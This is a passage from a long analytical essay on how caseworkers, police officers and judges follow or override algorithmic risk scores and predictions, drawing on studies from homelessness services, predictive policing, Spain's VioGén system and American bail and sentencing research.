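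Staff were more willing to automate how clients were sorted into the shelter's support programmes. A new arrival could go automatically to a team that tries to house people quickly, and a long-term user with several bans or drug poisonings to a case manager. These decisions did not allocate housing. Masrani and colleagues describe a range from reluctance to willingness to hand over decisions, and suggest that the stakes and the type of data both matter. The evidence for willingness is thin because it comes largely from one interviewee describing a tool that did not exist. Security staff were also more willing than housing staff to follow a protocol based on the records.

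The committee could lift any number of bans, but it had limited time to find out which ones were unfair. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) likewise found that staffing, space and technology could prevent workers from using data as their service intended. Scarcity can therefore limit discretion even where workers can make unlimited exceptions.

### Reading override rates when places are scarce

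If override rates reflect capacity as well as judgement, a manager cannot use them alone to compare workers. Two caseworkers might judge every household identically and still have different upgrade rates because one worked in a month when more people moved out. A fairer comparison would use weeks with similar numbers of vacancies and count upgrades separately from rationing.

Even the average benefit of an override can be a misleading measure of a worker's judgement. In the invented example, a worker with one override uses it in the first period only for gains above 0.625, which average about 0.81. With two overrides, she accepts gains above 0.375, which average about 0.69. Her average falls even though her judgement is the same and she helps more people.

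A caseworker who follows the default may think a family should have transitional housing but have no place to offer, or may be saving the last place for someone in more danger. If an agency trains a tool on her decisions, the tool may learn to recommend shelters for such families. Agencies could reduce this risk by recording vacancies at the time of each decision and letting workers note what they would have chosen if a place had been free.

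Because capacity affects decisions, the help a household gets can depend on the week it asks. This is hard to avoid when places are limited, but an agency will miss it if it treats every override as a professional judgement about need.

Pokharel and colleagues suggest that decision tools should help workers judge both which cases deserve an override and when to use one. Such a tool would need a reliable estimate of what future overrides could achieve, and the St. Louis data do not measure those gains directly. It would also sometimes recommend that a caseworker refuse a family a place in order to save it for another family that might arrive next week. Her professional standards may require her to serve the family she has met, even if that leaves no place for a family in greater danger.

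## Police officers and predictions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Spain

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where offences are likely, or who is likely to commit or suffer them. A common version marks small areas on a map and suggests that officers spend time there. An officer who thinks the map is wrong can drive somewhere else, and often nobody notices. A quiet shift does not show whether the prediction was correct.

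### Points for following the map

For *The ‘uberization of policing’*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four large British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, when the forces were designing or trying out predictive software. A chief inspector who was helping to develop one tool wanted it on officers' smartphones, where it would direct them to a hotspot and set a task there, such as 20 minutes of foot patrol. He compared this to the way Uber sends drivers to passengers.

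He complained that officers on existing patrols liked to drive towards city centres on the fast main roads, so they missed hotspots in the side streets. He and a software developer expected officers to resist detailed instructions, and both proposed turning compliance into a game. An officer would earn a point for reaching a hotspot and another for completing a task, such as calling at a convenience store that had been robbed before. The force could publish the scores, and superiors could praise the highest scorers. But points for attendance would reward an officer for sitting in a hotspot where patrolling served no purpose, and penalise one who left for a good reason.

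Officers who had used the tools often said that the predictions were obvious. The head of a digital policing unit said that software had predicted shop theft in shopping malls. A detective inspector who tried a domestic violence tool found that it picked out people and places she already expected. Specialists added that victims underreport many of the crimes they handle, which leaves the software little data to learn from. One specialist felt disrespected by the idea that a machine would replace his expertise.

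A prediction that officers find obvious may still be correct, so this complaint is no reason to override it. The complaint does suggest that the tool adds little for experienced officers, though it might help someone new to the unit. Agreement between an officer and the software is weak evidence that a prediction is correct, because both may rely on the same records. Members of an intelligence unit admitted that the software could only return information that officers had already supplied.

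The other main complaint was that those records were biased. One officer said that police disproportionately stopped young Black men, so a tool that learned from stop-and-search data would point officers back to them. Another said that "hotspots get hotter" because patrols produce more records of the places they visit. In an invented example, two streets each have 20 minor offences a week, and police record ten of them on the street they patrol but only four on the other. If the software keeps sending the patrol to the street with more recorded crime, after five weeks police will have recorded 50 offences on the first street and 20 on the second, although each had 100.

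A data analyst suggested throwing out old, biased data, but said that police organisations were obsessed with hoarding it. Others wanted a second algorithm to correct the first, but the forces had not yet put this into practice. Many officers preferred to make the decision themselves. That may stop the software from reinforcing the bias, but it returns the decision to the profession whose stops biased the records. An officer who discounts a hotspot because she knows the stops behind it were unjustified is scrutinising the tool, but this makes no difference to residents if she still patrols the same estate out of habit.

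The most sceptical officers said they would switch the software off, or switch it on and rarely follow it. The second plan would defeat the points scheme, because officers would only appear to comply. These officers were describing what they intended to do, and the article records attitudes much more than conduct. Sandhu and Fussey also observed police workshops and meetings but did not analyse those observations in the article. Their 40 interviewees included developers, analysts and managers, so the interviews cannot show what share of patrol officers ignored a prediction.

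Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Use-Cases* that British forces later gave up PredPol, the best-known commercial product, after unsuccessful trials and public controversy. They interviewed 40 Police Scotland staff in the summer of 2023 and found that staff distanced themselves from risk assessment tools and facial recognition. Staff worried more about outdated systems, leaders whose goals differed from those of operational officers, and the loss of aspects of policing that data capture badly. For example, they often looked people up in a database of vulnerable people because the crime database designed for the job was slower. Only 15 of the 40 were operational officers, and data staff were over-represented. The force reviewed the paper before publication and requested minor amendments, which Kearney and colleagues say did not change their findings.

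### What patrol officers mean by craft

British interviewees defended experience in general terms. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher describe officers' experience in Philadelphia in more detail in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer’s craft*. They adopt a definition of police craft as "the knowledge, skill, and judgment patrol officers acquire through their daily experiences". This includes knowing who will be where and when, and how people are likely to react to an officer. An algorithm may treat two street corners as alike because each has a bus stop and an all-night takeaway, while an officer knows who waits for which bus and why a fight is more likely on one corner.

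The research was part of a randomised experiment from June 2015 to January 2016. For each shift, software called HunchLab marked three 500-foot squares in each police district. It forecast property crime during the day for three months, and violent crime in the evening and at night for another three. Some districts carried on as usual, some told officers about the squares at roll call, and others also assigned a marked or unmarked car to the squares. Researchers rode in these cars for just over 100 eight-hour shifts and took notes on what officers did and said.

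Officers mostly judged the software by the errors they could see. One complained that a homicide had happened in a square after it disappeared from the map. Two others said the same squares had come up three nights in a row without any violence. The researchers did not check this against the maps, and the developer had added a slight random element to make such repetition less likely.

Counting misses this way is a poor test, because violent crime in so small an area is rare even when the forecast is good. Suppose a square has a 1 in 200 chance of violent crime on each shift, far above the average for its district. An officer who patrols it for 60 shifts still has about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing any (0.995^60). If her presence deters offenders, that chance is higher. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no case in which an officer in a predicted square came across the predicted kind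 of crime in progress.

Officers had better grounds for another criticism. After a homicide about a block outside one square, they expected the software to move the square, since shootings can provoke retaliation nearby. Earlier research supports their reasoning. HunchLab did account for one crime raising the risk of another nearby, but it may have given this too little weight in this case, or the officers may have misunderstood what it used. Someone could find out by comparing the forecasts with later shootings.

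Some officers thought prediction was impossible in principle, an objection that no comparison could resolve. One pointed to a man petting a watering can and asked how anyone could predict the next burglary. Yet some of these officers wanted the software to perform better, and many accepted ordinary crime maps made from the same data. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers were more receptive to the maps because they could interpret them themselves.

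Some of the anger was about staffing and had little to do with the forecasts' accuracy. The department provided no extra cars for the experiment, and officers assigned to the squares did not have to answer radio calls elsewhere. They could still back up a colleague who needed help, but not everyone understood this at first. Officers sitting in a quiet square while calls came in about guns and fights felt they were letting colleagues down. An officer who left for that reason was following a serious professional norm, but her leaving is not evidence that the forecast was wrong.

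Some officers also learned from the squares. One had worked in her district for years and was surprised by how many of its streets she had never patrolled. Her experience weakens the claim that officers already know their area, and it supports the British chief inspector's complaint about side streets. Other officers had time to talk to residents and gather information.

The experiment found some positive results, but only for marked cars in the squares predicted for property crime. Several officers told the researchers to ask them where the squares should go, but the experiment compared the software only with normal patrols, so it did not test whether experienced officers would have chosen better squares.

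### Fraud reports at the Dutch police

The Dutch police have used software for a more routine job, processing reports of online fraud. *Algorithmization at the Dutch National Police* (Soares, 2021), an early abstract of the research, identifies the software as the Intelligent Crime Reporting tool. The staff who assess the reports work at screens and don't meet the people who file them, but they still judge individual cases.

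Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) observed this work for 45 hours and held 12 in-depth interviews. The assessors used the software for administrative tasks. It gave them structured data and left them more time for assessments that needed careful judgement. They ignored the software's advice on the decision itself and relied mostly on their own professional judgement.

The researchers watched workers on the job, so this is stronger evidence than the British interviews that workers actually disregard a tool. It also shows that people can accept one part of a system and reject another.

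Soares and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how to persuade staff to follow an algorithm's advice, as well as how to make that advice accurate. But more persuasive advice would make decisions worse if the assessors are better than the tool at spotting fraud. The observations show what the assessors did with the advice, but not whether they or the tool were right more often when they disagreed.

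For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 data professionals who design, build and manage the Dutch force's algorithmic systems. The interviewees had discretion in their work and recognised values such as privacy and fairness, but they argued in various ways that their own responsibility for those values was limited. Bovens and Zouridis had predicted that discretion would move to system designers, and in this case it did, but without a matching sense of responsibility. An assessor who ignores a tool's bad recommendation can prevent it from affecting one report, but she is unlikely to get the tool corrected unless she tells someone who thinks correcting it is their job.

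### When the advice fits a stereotype

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) report three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. They tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about an ethnic group, which is a form of selective adherence.

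Each participant played a member of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. A table showed a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to rely on the score or the evaluation.

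The first experiment, in February 2020, involved 605 members of the public. Among those shown an algorithm's score, 11.5 per cent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, as did 11.9 per cent of those shown a human expert's score. Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. A second experiment with 904 people again found no reliable difference between the two groups.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, but the task made the bias easy to avoid. The contrary evidence was in the same small table as the score, whereas a busy worker might have to open a file to find it. Participants also made only one decision, so they could not grow used to a tool that was usually right. The experiment does not show that they decided well, because if the claim of 95 per cent accuracy was true, most of them may have been wrong to override the score.

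In the second experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher also had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and, for others, the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The third experiment repeated this in February 2021 with 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed that teacher.

| Source of the score | Public, Dutch name | Public, Moroccan name | Civil servants, Dutch name | Civil servants, Moroccan name |
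|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Human expert | 6.2% | 12.9% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Both together | 8.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Members of the public were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.042 in the planned one-sided test, which covers only an effect in the expected direction, and 0.083 in the usual two-sided test. Almost all of the difference came from people who were shown a human expert's score. It was one percentage point among those shown an algorithm's score, but the experiment was too small to establish that the name mattered less in that group. The results give some reason to think that stereotypes affect how people use advice, but little direct evidence that they affect how people use an algorithm's advice.

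The pattern reversed among civil servants. They were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name, and less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (4.8 per cent) than when it came from the expert (8.6 per cent). The Dutch government had resigned a month earlier over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that included nationality as a risk factor, and officials had checked the people it flagged. The authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of government algorithms.

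Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. As evidence, they cite their finding of no reliable difference between algorithm and expert among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. But these civil servants answered through a government-linked panel and may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Professional training might also explain part of the contrast with the public, though the researchers doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. If the scandal was the cause, nobody knows how long its effect lasted.

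### When the advice fits the officer's own judgement

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. They varied whether the recommendations agreed with the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether they included an explanation. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their judgement, but tended to stay with their own view when a recommendation conflicted with it. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

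The experiment began as a master's thesis with 124 participants, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021). If about half of them got explanations, the study could have detected a moderate effect but might easily have missed a small one. A good explanation should also raise trust in sound advice and lower it in bad advice, and these effects could cancel out in an average. Still, the result gives agencies reason to doubt that explanations will make officers reconsider, because an officer can learn exactly why the software chose a street and still believe she has relevant knowledge that it lacks.

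Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) report a similar result for psychologists in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*. The psychologists trusted a tool's triage advice more, and accepted it more often, when it agreed with expert judgement.

Trusting advice more when it agrees with you can be rational. Suppose an officer correctly identifies which of two streets a suspect took 70 per cent of the time, a tool does so 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

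- Both are right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right in 56 of every 62 cases, or about 90 per cent.
- The tool alone is right in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of cases and the officer alone in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent. When they disagree, the tool is therefore right in 24 of every 38 cases, or about 63 per cent.

An officer should trust a tool less when it disagrees with her, but she should still follow it if it is more accurate than she is. If she is more accurate, she should keep her own answer. Lower trust in unwelcome advice therefore does not prove bias, and whether an officer is wrong never to change her mind depends on how accurate she is. Agreement between the officer and the tool is also weaker evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes, which is likely when both have learned from the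 same police records.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who keep to their own judgement can correct faulty recommendations, but can also reject recommendations that would have corrected the officers' own mistakes.

### Partner violence in Spain

Spanish police seem to treat predictions very differently. Since 2007, the Interior Ministry has run VioGén, a system for monitoring cases of violence against women by partners and former partners. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a standard questionnaire about matters such as the severity of the violence, threats, weapons and her vulnerability. The version introduced in 2019 had 35 indicators. The software weighted the answers and assigned one of five risk levels: "unappreciated" (no particular risk detected), low, medium, high or extreme. Each level came with its own protective measures, and police reassessed the risk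 as a case developed.

Officers could raise the level but not lower it, and they seldom raised it. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch cited research from 2014 which found that officers had kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave the *New York Times* about the same figure in 2024 and said that police were trained to overrule the system when the evidence called for it.

The figure shows that officers rarely used the one correction open to them, raising the risk level, in a system where a score that is too low can leave a woman without protection. It is not a simple measure of uncritical use, because an officer who thought a level too high could not lower it, and her disagreement would count as acceptance. Officers also supplied the answers, as the Polish employment advisers did, and could have influenced the result through how they asked a question or understood a frightened woman's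 reply.

Spanish officers who assessed risk faced different incentives from officers on patrol. A Philadelphia officer who left her square could answer calls that her colleagues thought more urgent. A Spanish officer who raised a woman's risk level committed her force to more work, while leaving it unchanged let her point to the official result if something went wrong. Her decision also stayed on file, whereas hardly anyone would know which street a patrol car had skipped.

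The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, criticised this reliance on the automatic result in 2022. It used public information and interviews with women because the ministry had not given it access to the system. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at low or negligible risk. In those cases, a worried officer with the time and confidence to raise the level might have made a difference. The figure is not the tool's error rate, since most women who report abuse receive one of the lower ratings and even a good tool would miss some killings.

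In January 2025 the ministry introduced a redesigned version, VioGén 2, which removed the "unappreciated" level, making low the lowest rating for an active case. This protects some women from a mistaken all-clear without relying on an officer to notice the mistake, but it does not make officers more likely to question a low rating.

### Telling scrutiny from loyalty to a first opinion

Scepticism helps only if officers are more likely to reject bad forecasts than good ones. An officer who believes that no computer can predict crime will reject both, and her decisions will be as accurate as they would be without the software. To improve on her first opinion, she has to sometimes defer to the tool when it is right and she is wrong.

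Whether the tool agrees with her and whether it is right are separate matters, and a useful study would vary both.

| The tool's recommendation | An officer who scrutinises it | An officer loyal to her first opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with her and is right | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Agrees with her and is wrong | Sometimes finds the fault | Accepts it |
| Disagrees with her and is right | Often changes her mind | Rejects it |
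| Disagrees with her and is wrong | Usually rejects it | Rejects it |

The two officers behave differently only in the middle rows. Interviews about bad predictions mostly concern the last row, where loyalty to a first opinion looks the same as scrutiny of the prediction. The recorded child-protection meetings in Douglas County came closer to a test, because teams had to decide before they saw the score. No team questioned a score it agreed with. The best evidence for scrutiny comes from Allegheny County's faulty scores. When the screen showed too low a score, screeners there often responded to the family's real history. Loyalty to a first opinion would not explain this unless that opinion was already based on the file.

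The reasons officers give can also help in judging their decisions. "They released his brother yesterday" is a specific fact that a colleague can check and the software may not have. "I've worked here ten years" is less useful, because an officer can work that long without learning how often she was wrong. Experience counts for more when officers find out what happened after their decisions, but on patrol they rarely learn what happened on the streets they did not visit.

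A police force could run the test on burglary, which householders report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Before each shift, officers would mark the three squares where they expected burglaries, then see the software's choices and mark a final three. The force would keep extra patrols out of all the chosen squares during the trial, because patrols might deter burglaries and distort the comparison, and would count the burglaries in each set. Officers' judgment would deserve some deference if their first choices contained more burglaries than the software's. If their final choices contained more than either, the officers would have shown that they knew when to change their minds.

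The fraud assessors could do much the same by recording a decision before seeing the advice. The police would also have to investigate a random sample of the reports the assessors wanted to close, because otherwise nobody would learn which of them involved fraud.

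## Judges and risk scores in American courts

Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many American courts, the judge has a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Courts record what released defendants do next, and some assign cases by rota, so researchers can compare judges who saw similar defendants. Researchers have also compared judges' choices with the software's, which police forces have rarely done for their officers. In the most detailed study, most judges did badly in that comparison.

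### Meehl and the broken leg

The case against expert discretion predates the software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. The experts often had more information, but they weighed it differently from case to case, whereas a formula gives a fact the same weight every time.

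Meehl also described a case in which any sensible person would set the formula aside. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the formula's data, but anyone would know that the injury will keep him at home.

People who defend discretion like this example, but it sets a demanding standard. The broken leg is beyond doubt and almost settles the question, which is seldom true of the facts that make an expert hesitate. Suppose a formula is right in 80 per cent of cases and an expert overrides it 80 times. In 20 of those cases she has found a real broken leg and corrects an error. In the other 60, her reason has no bearing on the outcome. The formula was right in 48 of these and wrong in 12, so she corrects 12 more errors by luck and creates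 48. In total, she creates 48 errors and corrects only 32, even though she recognised 20 real exceptions.

### Kentucky's bail reform

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the change, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and the rise was larger for people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because, Stevenson said, judges "were going back to their prior ways."

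The reform achieved less than the 13 points suggest. Stevenson found that only slightly more defendants left jail before trial, and that missed court dates and new offences both rose. A judge who became stricter again might have been responding to the missed dates or drifting back into habit, and her release rate would look the same in either case.

The economist Alex Albright tested whether a recommendation affects Kentucky judges' decisions separately from the prediction behind it. Judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, so Albright could compare decisions on defendants with similar scores. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. In *Who decides?*, an account written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) stresses that judges' decisions changed even where the predictions did not.

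Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release a defendant lets the judge share the blame for a mistake. The public may blame her if she releases a man who then hurts someone, while hardly anyone will notice if she jails a harmless man. On this account, the tool worked partly by reducing the blame judges risked when they released people, and a judge could follow it without learning anything about the defendant.

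In slides on an earlier draft, Albright reports that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, which made Black defendants more likely to face stricter bail terms. The screeners in Allegheny County, by contrast, narrowed the racial gap that their scores would have produced. Differences between defendants that the score leaves out might account for some of the Kentucky gap, but a court that adopts a tool to make treatment more equal still needs to monitor whose recommendations judges override.

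Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across Kentucky's regions. Her finding is compatible with Albright's because she studied whether the law changed those disparities, while Albright studied the defendants for whom judges overrode lenient recommendations.

### Sixty-two judges and one tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against judges' overrides. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. Each judge saw two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges could override the tool for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the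 people it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

A lenient judge will usually override a strict tool, but that alone doesn't make her a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the 85 per cent with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended. This comparison measures the combined effect of a judge's overrides, so it doesn't show what share of them were right.

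Misconduct was an average of 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's, a 15 per cent increase. The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The remaining 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the tool. The version published in 2025 keeps the 90 and 10 per cent findings.

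Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose record was one point worse than the tool's in the earlier half was on average 0.69 points worse than the tool in the later half, so luck does not explain the pattern.

But these judges had little chance to find a broken leg. They generally decided from a printed report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, the judge typically asked him nothing, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain facts that the tool ignored, such as homelessness or a detailed description of the charge. But a hotline screener who has just questioned a caller knows much more that her tool doesn't, so the 90 per cent figure may not apply to her.

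### What jailed defendants would have done

Nobody knows whether a defendant who was jailed would have skipped his court date if released. This prevents a direct comparison between judges and the tool, because the tool would have released some of the people whom a judge jailed. If the researchers had assumed the best about all of them, or the worst, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

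Angelova and colleagues used the rota to narrow this range. Judges on the same kind of shift got similar defendants, but some released about 70 per cent of them and others more than 95 per cent. In an invented example, the misconduct rate among released defendants is 12 per cent for judges who release 70 per cent, 13 per cent for judges who release 80 per cent, and 14 per cent for judges who release 90 per cent. If the trend continues, the rate would be 15 per cent for a judge who released everyone. That is an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those whom real judges jailed.

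The researchers then repeated the exercise for each risk score, using only the defendants at or below it. Each result estimates the misconduct rate if the tool had released everyone up to that score. The line hardly needs extending for low scores, because some judges released nearly all of these defendants. The tool recommended releasing 84.5 per cent of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for that group was 13.8 per cent. A judge who released the same share and saw misconduct of 17 per cent would be 3.2 percentage points worse than the tool.

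The same estimates suggest that the tool did only slightly better than random selection. Estimated misconduct across all defendants was 14.7 per cent, so releasing the 84.5 per cent selected by the tool would have produced a misconduct rate less than one percentage point lower than releasing the same number at random.

The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much shakier than the claim that they did worse than the tool. Among the 83 per cent of defendants who were actually free before trial, misconduct was 15.9 per cent. For the average across everyone to be 14.7 per cent, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent:

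(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 8.8.

Judges would then have jailed safer people than the ones they released. That would be an astonishing failure, but the conclusion depends on a small difference. The estimate of 14.7 has a standard error of one point, and adding that point would raise the rate for jailed defendants to almost 15 per cent. The usual margin of error is about 28 points either way for the 69 per cent figure and 12 points for the 90 per cent figure. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed a range of outcomes for everyone beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool.

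The method also treats misconduct as depending on the defendant and not on the judge who released him. That is doubtful because judges in this city attached different conditions to release.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced less favourable results. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that a risk assessment did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate. They evaluated the tool's actual recommendations, whereas Angelova and colleagues set the tool's release rate to match each judge's. Both findings can be true, because a tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

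### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues also compared a "high-skill" group of judges with the rest. The group included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90 per cent, so some members probably did do worse. Overall, the group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the tool, while the other judges had 3.5 points more.

The better judges did not override the risk scores less often than the others, and they did not differ in years of experience. The second finding weakens the argument that long service justifies discretion. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only one of the eight characteristics the researchers tested that stood out, so it may be due to chance.

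Both groups of judges used the facts in the tool's formula in nearly the same way, but they differed in which other facts they treated as reasons to depart from it. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact was much help in predicting risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts predicted misconduct.

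The better judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. Some of their success may come from helping people stay out of trouble after release. If so, that part of their success has little to do with predicting risk better than the score, and a court could copy their approach without changing its rules on overrides.

In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the better-performing judges said they put less weight on a defendant's race and more on mental health, drug use and money. These differences are only borderline significant because the sample is so small. The court records offer some support, since judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller racial gaps than it did.

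### Bad news and football

Judges' feelings and recent events can also influence overrides. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points, then returned to normal. The drop occurred even though the case gave them almost no information about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually made the earlier release decision.

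Judges' extra detentions fell mostly on people the tool rated low risk and recommended releasing. Release rates dropped by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Only the weaker judges reacted, though the difference between them and the better judges is of borderline statistical significance. Misconduct among the people released barely changed, so there is no sign that the extra caution made anyone safer, but the estimate is too rough to rule out a modest benefit.

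It is hard to say whether fear or just a vivid memory explains this. A football result is a cleaner test of mood because it has nothing to do with crime. The economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan tested this in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), using juvenile court decisions in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012. Judges imposed longer sentences in the week after the state's best-known college team unexpectedly lost, but an unexpected win had no effect. The increase came from judges who had studied at that university, and it fell mainly on Black juveniles.

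A judge's disappointment on Monday morning over his team's loss has nothing to do with the child in front of him, unlike a social worker's unease in a family's home, which may be a response to something there. But the judge may experience his disappointment as a sense that the case is serious. A risk score does not go up when the team loses, but that protects a defendant only if the judge follows the score.

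Public pressure has a similar effect, though it pushes judges towards the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. This fits Albright's idea of cover, and it means that closer agreement with a tool can be a sign that judges are nervous.

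### When youth counts both ways

The discussion so far treats a judge's decision as a prediction. Sentencing is harder to assess because a court must also decide what someone deserves. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, gives the example of a 19-year-old woman whose friends drew her into stealing a car. Her age is a reason for a lighter sentence, since her brain is still developing and friends have more influence at 19, but it is also a reason to expect more crime from her, since young people reoffend more than older people.

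A risk score counts only the second reason. In the paper Sawyer was discussing, Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin attributed about 60 per cent of one widely used violence score to age. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" may conclude that the woman has a dangerous character when the label mostly reflects her age.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep those at low risk out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the scores but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. There was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

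In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but that judges regularly showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk. They linked this leniency to a long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor, because courts consider young people less culpable. They also warned that earlier studies may have mistaken judges' conflicting aims for prediction errors. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

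Suppose a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same theft, and their chances of another conviction are 40 and 15 per cent. The tool recommends prison only for the younger one, but the judge gives both probation. If the sole aim of sentencing is to prevent crime, she has made a mistake about the 19-year-old. If the standards of her profession require her to punish the young less, she may believe the 40 per cent figure and still be right to override the tool. An observer can't tell from the sentence alone whether she misjudged the risk or knowingly accepted it.

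Researchers could tell these apart by asking judges for a prediction as well as a sentence. Without those predictions, researchers can only infer the Virginia judges' motive from the pattern of sentences, which the published abstract describes only as "suggestive of alternative objectives". The inference is reasonable because treating youth as mitigation is an established legal practice, not one that Virginia's judges invented to resist a tool.

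A professional norm should also make judges act more alike, but in *Judging Risk*, the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found that Virginia's judges varied widely in how they used risk assessment and were divided about its value. A defendant's treatment therefore depended partly on the judge, whatever the profession as a whole believed about youth.

The tool had limits too. The Washington Informer reported that Stevenson and Doleac pointed out that, even under ideal conditions, risk predictions explain only a tiny fraction of the differences in who reoffends. If judges had always followed the score, they would have prevented fewer crimes than its supporters hoped, and young defendants would have lost the leniency that judges gave them.

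### How much the courts' other aims explain

Defenders of judges can argue that a court must do more than predict the next arrest. In sentencing, this is a good argument. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) note in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that sentencing judges must balance hard-to-measure aims such as retribution and mercy. A study that scored them on reoffending alone would count every act of mercy towards a risky defendant as a mistake.

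The argument that judges weigh goals the tool leaves out is much weaker for bail. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and courts told them so explicitly. The method also takes each judge's release rate as given, so a judge does not score worse for caring more about liberty than the tool's designers did. She scores worse only if she could have released just as many people with less misconduct.

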